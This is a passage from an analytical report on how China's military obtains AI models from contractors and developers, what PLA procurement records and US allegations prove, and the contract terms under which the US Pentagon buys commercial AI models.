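Foreign investment is a further obstacle. In 2021 companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the licenses. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, gave up its US listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Read strictly, the rule would exclude a developer such as Alibaba, which has shareholders all over the world, though Kania and Laskai thought officials might make exceptions for especially valuable companies. The rules may have changed since 2021. Tang cites a March 2025 article in a PLA newspaper that still described efforts to improve certification.

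Qualified companies then compete for the tender, and the PLA publishes some of the awards. A company that performs well on a publicly awarded contract can get follow-on work through invitation-only or sole-source contracts, which outsiders do not see.

Accounts conflict on how quickly the PLA buys commercial AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes a military that builds prototypes and buys quickly. But an anonymous employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained of long procurement cycles and strict cost control, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's international affairs site. Both accounts could be right if units set short deadlines for bidders and then take a long time to test, approve and pay. The evidence for slow procurement is weak, however, because it comes from one unnamed employee.

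PLA contracts for AI tools often go to companies that did not make the underlying model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models, so a contractor can download a model, connect it to a unit's documents or sensors, adapt it to the task and install it on hardware that the PLA accepts. One such contractor is Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT firm in a coal-mining region. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the firm advertises its use of Huawei's Ascend chips.

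The final step, use on a military network, is the hardest to document. An award notice does not prove that the contractor delivered a working system or that soldiers use it. A network with no internet connection cannot reach a developer's servers, so the contractor has to put the model's weights on the PLA's own machines, which gives the PLA its own copy.

Contractors can also use published weights without the developer's cooperation. DeepSeek does not need a license, a clearance or a contract for its model to reach the PLA this way, and it may not know that it has. The qualification rules and the bar on foreign investors apply to the contractor. If a developer keeps its best model on its own servers, the contractor cannot install it without the developer's help.

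### Laboratories, universities and funds

A joint laboratory can give the military time with the developer's engineers, which a download cannot. Baidu set up a laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense company, and the laboratory reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Huawei has researched 5G with a PLA university. Kania and Laskai call such evidence "oblique". It shows that the partners worked on subjects of military interest, but not whether either company handed over a model or only shared its expertise. It also dates from 2021 or earlier.

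The university path is better documented. Several hundred Chinese universities take military funding, teach military students or do defense research, often openly. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study in January 2024 on using AI to direct weapons in a naval battle, and that six days later the armed forces announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions about targets. A patent filing shows intent and some technical work, but it does not show that the armed forces have such a weapon.

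Universities can also take over work that a developer declines. A university team with enough computing power could retrain a published model for a military task, and the developer would have no part in the decision.

Investment funds work more slowly, by deciding which companies grow. Kania and Laskai counted over 35 funds for military-civil fusion set up since 2015, with planned capital of about $68.5 billion. They doubted that the funds had raised or spent the full amount, and suspected that some of the money went back to the state-owned arms industry. Beijing also has general AI funds. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes one of them, an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, as part of industrial policy for the whole sector, so an investment from such a fund is poor evidence that a company does military work.

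### Why private companies want the contracts

Most of the published AI contracts are small, yet McFaul and colleagues found thousands of bidders. To explain this, they point to the closed contracts that can follow, which may pay better than civilian sales because competition keeps civilian margins low. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and improve their reputation.

Charles Sun, a policy analyst, offered a more political explanation in The Diplomat in March 2026, reposted by QOSHE as *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). US export controls have made Nvidia's advanced chips harder to buy in China, so firms that want government work have turned to Huawei's processors. In his view, this makes them more dependent on the state and gives them a reason to demonstrate their loyalty, which a PLA contract lets them do visibly.

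The second part of Sun's explanation is speed. Since any contractor can download DeepSeek's models, bidders compete on how fast they can customize one and deliver a working system. A small firm can often do this faster than a state conglomerate. Sun adds that purges have removed more than 100 senior officers, many in cases tied to procurement corruption. Companies that relied on contacts in the procurement system have lost some of their advantage.

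The explanation fits 100 Trust well. The firm has 266 employees, a clearance for classified projects and some of the largest DeepSeek contracts. But in February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid. Sun argues that the pressure to move fast also tempts firms to exaggerate what they can do, which makes the number of contracts a poor measure of capability.

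Sun's evidence does not support his claim that the pattern is "structurally predictable". He relies largely on one company, and a firm may advertise Huawei chips simply because the customer requires them. State-owned groups and research institutions still lead among the largest suppliers in the CSET data. His point about speed is stronger, because it follows from the free availability of the models and agrees with Jamestown's findings on who wins the contracts.

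These motives apply mainly to contractors. A large developer with customers abroad has more to lose, since visible military work could bring sanctions and bad publicity. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba rejected the claim that it supports the PLA. A small contractor has less to fear from such a list because, as Sun points out, its owner can dissolve the company and register the same team under a new name.

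### Informal levers over developers

Officials can press a reluctant developer without relying on the assistance laws, for example through Party committees inside technology companies. Kania and Laskai list these committees, along with financing that depends on serving Party goals, among the ways Xi has tightened control. They also cite corporate governance studies which found that even state-owned companies do not always follow Party orders, and that some comply only for show. In private companies, the political connections of the board or the chief executive seemed to matter most. The committees are well documented, but no public case appears to show one delivering a model to the PLA.

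Even a small shareholding can give the state influence over a company. In some Chinese internet companies, a state-backed investor holds around 1 percent of a subsidiary, with special rights such as a board seat. A director appointed by the investor could learn about a model before its release and object to the company's plans. This would help officials apply pressure, but would not by itself let them transfer the model's weights to the military. Evidence that officials have used such a stake for military purposes is lacking.

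A government can invest in an AI company without gaining formal control of it, as China did with DeepSeek. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarizes a Chinese report on the company's 50 billion yuan funding round, in which the Chinese government was one of the investors. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control, though the government may have gained goodwill and information.

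Licenses give officials more direct leverage, at least over companies that want military work. The PLA can refuse to clear a supplier or ban one, as it did with 100 Trust. That ban was for fraud, however, so it is not evidence that officials withdraw licenses from companies that turn the PLA down. A developer that has never sought military work has no military license to lose, but regulators could still make its civilian business difficult, since a company needs their approval to offer a chatbot to the public in China.

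Access to chips and computing power may matter more to a developer than any license, because it cannot train new models without them. RAND describes a national network that pools computing resources, and subsidized computing for AI companies. But it also found that the state allocates chips inefficiently, which suggests that officials do not use them to exert precise control over companies. The largest companies also have other sources of chips. According to ETO's summary of a Chinese report from June 2026, they buy Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly. The state's influence through computing is probably strongest over small contractors that have to use Huawei hardware, and weakest over the big developers whose models the PLA most wants.

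Similarly, the documented subsidies for registered military suppliers reward companies that have already agreed to take part. Evidence that officials cut a company's subsidy after the company refused to take part would prove pressure, but the main studies of the policy do not cite such a case.

Limits on travel are the least well documented. News reports since 2025 have described restrictions on foreign trips by staff at some Chinese AI companies. These restrictions could keep researchers from joining foreign employers or revealing secrets abroad, and would make it harder for unhappy engineers to leave. They are consistent with the state protecting technology as well as with it extracting technology from companies, so they are weak evidence about military access.

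Chinese companies have sometimes resisted government requests for data. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it delayed and then supplied the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give customer data to the central bank for a credit-scoring program. These cases predate 2021, and the crackdown on technology companies that followed may have made refusal rarer. They also involved civilian regulators. A developer might be slower to defy the army, or quicker if its foreign business were at stake, and no public case settles which is more likely.

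### How well the policy works

US officials have said that China's armed forces can draw on every Chinese company. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law"; Mike Pence, then vice president, had made a similar claim. According to Asia Times, a State Department report of August 2025 described China as systematically removing the barriers between its civilian and defense sectors and diverting foreign technology to the PLA. In *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, Lee (2025) credits a "whole-of-society approach" with speeding up the PLA's modernization.

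Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state can force a company to hand over a technology, with or without a law, if it wants the technology badly enough. In CNAS (2021), a shorter article, they add that Chinese companies have on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But they dispute that this happens routinely. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defense work, mostly in minor roles, compared with less than 1 percent in 2010. State-owned groups protected their monopolies, licenses were slow to obtain, and most technology companies could earn more elsewhere.

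They argue mainly that officials cannot force thousands of companies to work together well for years. A modern weapon requires this because its tens of thousands of components come from thousands of suppliers. They say most fusion policies therefore consist of incentives, but they accept that coercion can work selectively, against a particular invention.

Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, still told a US congressional commission that the policy was a consequential part of China's strategy and might have most effect in new fields such as AI. More recent evidence is also mixed. Tang takes the repeated promises of reform as a sign that obstacles remain, but thinks the PLA could make a significant leap if officials carry out the current plan. McFaul and colleagues found that private firms played a substantial part in the PLA's published AI purchases, but could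 not tell whether military-civil fusion was the reason.

The case for friction is weaker for AI models than for weapons. A model is one file, or a small set of files, from one developer, so it is much closer to the particular invention that the state could take by selective pressure. The 2 percent figure also matters less because the PLA needs only a few good models and enough contractors to install them, rather than thousands of AI companies. It already has both where developers publish their weights. Friction should still slow the later work of connecting a model to military data, testing it and keeping it up to date.

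Pompeo and Pence nevertheless go too far. They treat the state's ability to coerce companies as a legal duty on those companies, which Kania and Laskai could not find. A contract to install DeepSeek's published models is not evidence of such a duty either. A documented case of a developer giving the PLA weights that it had kept from the public would be much stronger evidence, but it would not show whether the developer had been forced, paid or persuaded.

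## Checking what Chinese procurement records prove

The PLA publishes some of its requests for bids and contract awards, and researchers have collected thousands of them. These records are the best public evidence of what AI the Chinese military buys and from whom. They reveal much less about the companies that developed the underlying models.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI or autonomous systems that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They believe this is the largest collection of award notices in any public study. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked part of the model's work by hand. Their broad definition of AI covers autonomous vehicles, virtual reality platforms and logistics systems as well as language and vision models, so many of these contracts don't involve the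 kind of model that DeepSeek makes.

The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where they could, then examined the 338 organizations that had won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and nontraditional vendors, which they defined as companies that do not report state ownership.

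| Supplier type | Organizations | Contracts | Published contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | about 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) |

The number of contracts with state-owned companies is an estimate based on their average value and the share with no published price. The values are incomplete for all three groups, most of all for research institutions, where 36 percent of contracts had no published price.

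Nontraditional vendors make up almost three-quarters of the organizations but won just under half of the contracts in this group and only about a quarter of the money. Private companies therefore now dominate the PLA's AI purchases only in the number of suppliers. The average contract won by a state-owned enterprise was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for either of the other groups. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties.

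The sorting also depends on what companies disclose. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden counts as a nontraditional vendor, although its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

The sample also contains no classified contracts and is missing some notices from the first four months of 2023. Most of the 1,560 winners had only one award, and the study did not sort those winners into types. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents all of the PLA's AI purchases.

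A bigger problem for anyone trying to find out what the state gets from AI developers is that an award notice identifies the contractor, not the model's developer. Of the nontraditional vendors the study profiles, only iFlytek Digital has close ties to a major language model developer. It won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. Its former parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners.

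Of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters the study located, only five were in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. This suggests that the leading developers there rarely sell directly to the PLA, but the evidence is weak because the PLA would be least likely to publish its most sensitive contracts.

### What the PLA asks for

A request for proposals usually describes the work in more detail than an award notice does. For its February 2026 study, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and reviewed a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, or for tools to make and detect deepfakes. At least one was for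 several large foundation models that would work together on video, images, speech and text.

These requests are good evidence of what PLA units want, but they do not show that anyone built it. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. It did not count the requests by technique or military task because many were vague or covered several at once, so its findings describe themes but not how common each one is.

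Outsiders also cannot easily check the study, although its quotations are specific enough to be credible. The requests are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents because they are sensitive, though it invites readers to ask about its sources.

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, so neither dataset covers the demand that followed.

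### DeepSeek in the tenders

Jamestown Foundation researchers found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of 2025 in which military units explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA platform the researchers searched posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these requests are a tiny share of military purchasing, but it is notable that so many units named one company's models.

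Contractors may earn much of their money from hardware rather than the model. Jamestown describes the defense contracts of Shanxi 100 Trust, the IT firm that won some of the largest awards, as contracts for AI hardware. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a large contract for a "DeepSeek system" may pay mostly for servers and installation.

Jamestown relied on papers by Chinese military and defense researchers for its account of the models' military value, and it did not test their claims. According to one paper from the National University of Defense Technology, DeepSeek's design let it train with roughly 40 percent less energy than GPT-4-class systems. But experts at a PLA artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms, and found that the more compact V3 sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice.

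Jamestown's clearest evidence of actual use comes from outside the tenders. In 2025, a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on two of the PLA's fighter jets, said his team was using DeepSeek. This is better evidence than a request for bids because he was describing his own team's work. But the institute belongs to a state-owned aircraft maker rather than the PLA, and he did not suggest that the company DeepSeek had helped. Jamestown also describes DeepSeek as moving closer to the party-state, but most of the evidence in its article is about who uses the models rather than what the company has done.

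Reuters reached similar findings in October 2025 after reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in these documents existed. Its count is lower than Jamestown's, so the real number of DeepSeek tenders is uncertain, but both sources found that PLA units were asking for DeepSeek by name.

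### What a DeepSeek contract proves

Suppose a private contractor wins a PLA tender to install a DeepSeek model on a unit's internal network. The contractor loads the published weights onto the unit's servers, and the unit tests the system, formally accepts it and pays. The acceptance and payment records prove that the military is using a model DeepSeek made, which the award notice alone would not.

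The records do not prove that DeepSeek cooperated, because the contractor needed nothing from the company except its public weights. DeepSeek's engineers might still have helped, but the award notice would look the same either way.

Compulsion is even harder to infer. Ordering a developer to help makes sense only if it could withhold something the job needs, such as an unreleased model or its engineers' time, and this job needed neither.

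Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would prove it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA uses a DeepSeek model | Acceptance and payment records; a unit's account of its own work | A patent, a research paper or a request for bids |
| DeepSeek cooperated | A contract or invoice naming the company; support records showing its engineers at work; authenticated messages in which its managers approve the help | Published weights on a military network; a contractor's advertisement |
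| The state compelled DeepSeek | A written order; records of a refusal followed by a threat or penalty; credible testimony from people involved | A contract with DeepSeek; a Party committee in the company; the company's silence |

An investigator who obtained a copy of the military's model could learn more by comparing it with DeepSeek's public releases. If it were a lightly altered version of a published model, the contractor or a university could have made the changes. If it were a model that DeepSeek had never released, it must have come from the company, but an employee could have copied it without permission or hackers could have stolen it. The investigator would still need documents or testimony to show that the company's managers had agreed to share it.

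A contract to install a closed model would be more informative, since the contractor would need the developer's help. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models and kept others closed, so an analyst who finds "Qwen" in a PLA tender needs to know which version the unit asked for.

### What US officials allege

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond open access to its models. The official cited more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and the defense industry, and said the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data.

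The 150 references have the same weakness as the tender in the example, since they could all come from contractors using public weights. The claim about technology services is much more serious because it describes work by DeepSeek itself, but the official produced no contract or other document to support it. Even if true, the claim would be evidence of cooperation, not compulsion, because the official alleged willing help.

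A year later, a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict exports to listed companies, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the reason for listing DeepSeek was its alleged contribution to both. The panel's approval suggests that officials from several agencies found the case persuasive, but outsiders cannot assess it without the evidence. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the allegation in public.

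The allegations against Alibaba are more specific. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that drew on declassified top-secret intelligence. According to Asia Times' summary of the report, the memo accused Alibaba of supporting PLA operations against US targets and giving the PLA access to customer data, including IP addresses and payment records. It also alleged that Alibaba employees had shared AI services and knowledge of unpatched software flaws with the PLA.

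If the memo is right, Alibaba's staff did far more than publish weights. But the published account only summarizes the intelligence, and it leaves open whether managers approved the help or an agency demanded it. China's intelligence law could have required some of this assistance, but the account mentions no order.

Alibaba called the accusations a malicious public relations effort to undermine a recent US-China trade truce. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as ‘no basis’ amid media reports* (2025) quotes the company as saying it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". This denial could be accurate even if PLA units run Qwen, since they can download many versions without dealing with Alibaba. But the company has a strong commercial reason to deny military ties, so its statement is not enough to show that it has none.

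### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The best-known official accusation is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which Congress required in Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The Pentagon must update it at least once a year until the end of 2030. Tencent has been on it since January 2025.

The latest full version of the Pentagon's 1260H list dates from June 8, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List*, it added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed. Alibaba and Baidu were among the additions. Press and law-firm accounts of the update do not mention DeepSeek, and they put the list's total at between 188 and about 200 entities.

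The Pentagon can list a company that operates directly or indirectly in the US if it judges that the company contributes to China's military or defense industrial base (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*). It can base that judgment on links to the state, as it did for the June additions, citing direct or indirect affiliations with Chinese state entities (Times of Oman, 2026, *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's "Chinese military company" list*). Such an affiliation, which might be an ownership stake or a research partnership, does not show that the company supplied the PLA with a model. The Pentagon also does not have to show that anyone forced the company to help.

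A company's absence from the list is also poor evidence that it has no military ties. In June the Pentagon removed ten companies because they did not operate in the US, a reason unrelated to any work they do for the PLA.

Diplomacy may have affected the timing as well. The Pentagon posted a similar list in February 2026 and withdrew it at once, ahead of President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing. A spokesperson said the department took it down to review it for updates, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. The February version dropped two large Chinese memory-chip makers, which the June version restored.

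Other parts of the US government have treated the same companies more leniently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 150,000 advanced US chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, though none had shipped. Officials may have judged the military risk acceptable or given more weight to trade. Either way, the Pentagon's listing of a company does not reflect a view shared across the US government.

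Listing bars a company from Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the Pentagon also may not buy its products through third parties. These restrictions fall short of full sanctions, but the indirect damage from listing can be greater than the direct damage. The Chinese drug services company WuXi AppTec joined the list in June, and within weeks customers and suppliers had canceled contracts or moved their work to competitors.

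### The list in court

Several companies have sued, and US judges have begun to examine how much evidence supports a listing. The WuXi case revealed the most about that evidence. National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains that the Pentagon had justified WuXi's listing in a single sentence, which claimed that the company was indirectly owned by a state body and indirectly affiliated with the PLA and the state agency for defense industry.

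The court found each reason factually deficient. The Pentagon had cited a "5.32% stake" linked to a state-owned aircraft group. That figure was the share of one fund's portfolio invested in WuXi, and the fund's stake in the company was closer to 0.001 percent. The government also relied on records of approved research in which WuXi appeared only as a laboratory outside the institutions doing the research.

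On August 7, 2026, the court barred the government from enforcing the listing while the case continued. The Pentagon removed WuXi in November, but "without prejudice to relisting", as Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) notes. The ruling therefore shows that the published case was poor, but it doesn't prove that WuXi has no military ties.

The drone maker DJI won a narrower victory a week later. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the unclassified record contained evidence that the state had assisted DJI through programs begun by China's military planners. But it found no public explanation of why the Pentagon believed DJI contributed to the defense industrial base, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. The court treated these as separate questions, so evidence that a company received state help does not by itself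 prove that it helped the military. The case went back to a lower court, which may examine the classified evidence, and DJI remains on the list.

On August 18 the same appeals court held that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, but left the company's listing in effect (Clough, 2026, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*). Hesai says the Pentagon must now show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a new decision (Global Times, 2026, *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD’s ‘Chinese military company’ designation*). If other companies get the same right, future listings should come with better explanations.

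Alibaba's case matters most for AI. The company sued in June, arguing that the listing had no basis in fact or law and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology. On October 26 a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction, but only against a rule that barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reported that the injunction left Alibaba on the list. The company was still listed at the end of November.

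The judge declined to rule on the listing until she had examined the administrative record, the evidence behind the Pentagon's decision, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026). The unclassified part of that record could give the public a first detailed look at the government's case against a leading Chinese AI developer. A document showing Alibaba's own staff supplying a model or service to the PLA would be the most useful evidence it could contain. A list of shareholdings and research partnerships would add little to what is already public, and any classified evidence may remain sealed whatever the court decides.

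## Reading the terms on which the US military buys AI models

Outsiders know more about the US military's AI contracts than about the PLA's, because officials and developers have published some of the terms. A willing seller can give the Pentagon new models soon after their release, permission for any lawful use, and a copy that runs on a military network. A compulsory order could get little more, except perhaps a model retrained without safeguards. The control the Pentagon gains from a purchase depends on a few contract clauses and on who operates the computers that run the model.

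### Three ways to buy

The Pentagon often starts with a prototype agreement, which lawyers call an "other transaction". Congress exempted these agreements from most of the rules on ordinary federal contracts, so the Pentagon and the company can negotiate permitted uses, software rights and termination almost from scratch. If the prototype works and the company won the agreement in competition, the Pentagon can award it a production contract without inviting other bids. OpenAI and Anthropic both received such agreements in 2025.

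An ordinary contract comes with standard clauses. Defense buyers have long had to accept the license a software company offers the public, unless it conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet the users' needs. This rule favors the developer's usage policy, but the exception for users' needs is broad. An official could argue that a license that bans weapons work does not meet a weapons laboratory's needs.

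The Pentagon can also buy a model through a cloud company or a main contractor, which resells it along with its own services. The developer may then have no contract with the government, and its usage policy binds the military only if the reseller includes it in the deal. The reseller or the military may also operate the computers that run the model, as with Claude.

### What the Pentagon has bought

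In 2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the contracts covered access to language models, cloud infrastructure and "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The contracts therefore let the Pentagon use the companies' technology but did not give it ownership. The $200 million was a maximum, and the Pentagon had agreed to spend less. When it announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million.

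Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon then opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial models to its staff, and planned to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The eight were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

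These eight companies sell different things. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX develop leading models of their own, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide the cloud on which models run. Nvidia makes chips and also publishes open-weight models, and Reflection is a start-up that builds open-weight models. The Pentagon could run an open-weight model on its own servers, while OpenAI keeps running its models itself. Readers cannot tell from the announcement alone which arrangement applies to each company.

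### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave its head of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

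Under Hegseth's term, the law is the only limit, and the Pentagon's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what the law allows. They may read the law strictly, but a developer without access to classified plans or legal opinions cannot easily check whether they do.

Anthropic had already given up much of its usage policy by the time its talks with the Pentagon failed. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights. It did not ask for an exception for weapons design, which its published policy bans. The Pentagon refused both exceptions and later excluded the company from its systems.

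OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term in February 2026 and then published part of its contract. The table compares the terms on the most disputed points.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | January memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Banned in its published policy, but not one of the two exceptions it requested | No ban in the published wording | Allowed if lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | Requested a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons | Model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | Allowed if lawful |
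| Surveillance of Americans | Requested a ban on mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | Allowed if lawful |

OpenAI's contract bans using its models to direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. Its main directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It dates the directive to January 2023 but puts no date on the "Department policy" that determines when human control is required.

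The surveillance clause, which OpenAI added on March 2 after criticism of the deal, is firmer. It covers personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, purchases that privacy advocates often describe as a gap in US law. But it prohibits only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information the military collects about Americans by accident. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

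OpenAI relies more on technical control than on these clauses. It refused to supply models without safety training or to install models on "edge" devices, such as a drone's own computer. Because it also runs the screening software, it could block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. Google is less able to do this if, as The Information reported, it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The same contract phrase can therefore give the Pentagon very different access in practice.

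The conditions that the other six companies obtained do not appear to be public. All eight accepted deployment for lawful use, but this does not show that they all gave up their safeguards.

### Rights, changes and the power to stop

Permission to use a model is less useful if the company can change or withdraw the model. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, addressed both problems in its contract clause for language models, issued in final form on September 28, 2026, and effective October 19. The clause applies to GSA's own purchases. Military units that buy through GSA contracts may be subject to it, but the Pentagon's own contracts follow separate rules.

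GSA's first draft, in March, gave the government much broader rights. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* describes an irrevocable license, lasting as long as the contract, to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose," a phrase the draft did not define. GSA published a narrower version in June. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and the protection of companies' intellectual property. But it said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. A developer that has only published its model may have no dealings with the contractor.

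Under the final version of the GSA clause, the company usually keeps the underlying model and the government gets a license to use it, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The government owns the data it puts in and the answers it gets out, and the company may not train models for other customers on that data without express permission. If the government pays for a customized version, the company keeps the underlying technology but faces limits on supplying that version to anyone else. When the contract ends, the company must delete the customized weights unless the contracting officer orders otherwise in writing.

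These rules do not give the government the base model's weights. General defense rules lead to the same result for most commercial models. For noncommercial software, the government gets its widest rights when it has paid for all the development, and much narrower ones when the company paid. Developers trained the leading models largely with private money, so the Pentagon has a weaker claim to them than to a version it paid someone to adapt.

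GSA also requires the contractor to give thirty days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. If the developer is a separate company and decides to retire the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning this, and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

Hegseth's memorandum instead prioritizes getting the newest models into military use within thirty days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. If developers agree, the Pentagon gets much of what priority access would give it and avoids being left with an outdated copy. But a new version may refuse requests that the old one answered, and a thirty-day target leaves little time to discover this before soldiers use it.

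The final GSA clause also overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq. A developer that relies on a usage policy posted on its website could therefore lose any restriction that conflicts with the clause. Negotiating the restriction into the contract would be safer.

A developer's last resort is to suspend the service, but that may be unlawful. GSA's standard terms for commercial products, which the new clause supplements, prevent a supplier from unilaterally suspending the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the agreement must keep providing the service while it pursues its claim. The government can normally end a federal contract at any time if it pays for the work already done. Crowell & Moring noted that to terminate a contract over a company's breach, GSA's June draft required officials only to give written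 notice and a chance to fix the problem.

OpenAI has said that it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". Many federal contracts do not give the contractor that right. OpenAI may have negotiated it, but the wording it published contains no termination clause. Because OpenAI controls the cloud, it has the technical means to stop the service whether or not the contract permits it.

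### The Pentagon's October guidance

The Pentagon has also gained a way to question the safeguards inside a model. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must include terms on these principles in new contracts and, where practicable, add them to an existing contract before using an option to extend it. A company that wants its contract extended therefore has a strong reason to accept the terms.

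John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, issued guidance to carry out this policy on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for choosing what a vendor must disclose, inviting bids and writing the contract. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the principles is mandatory.

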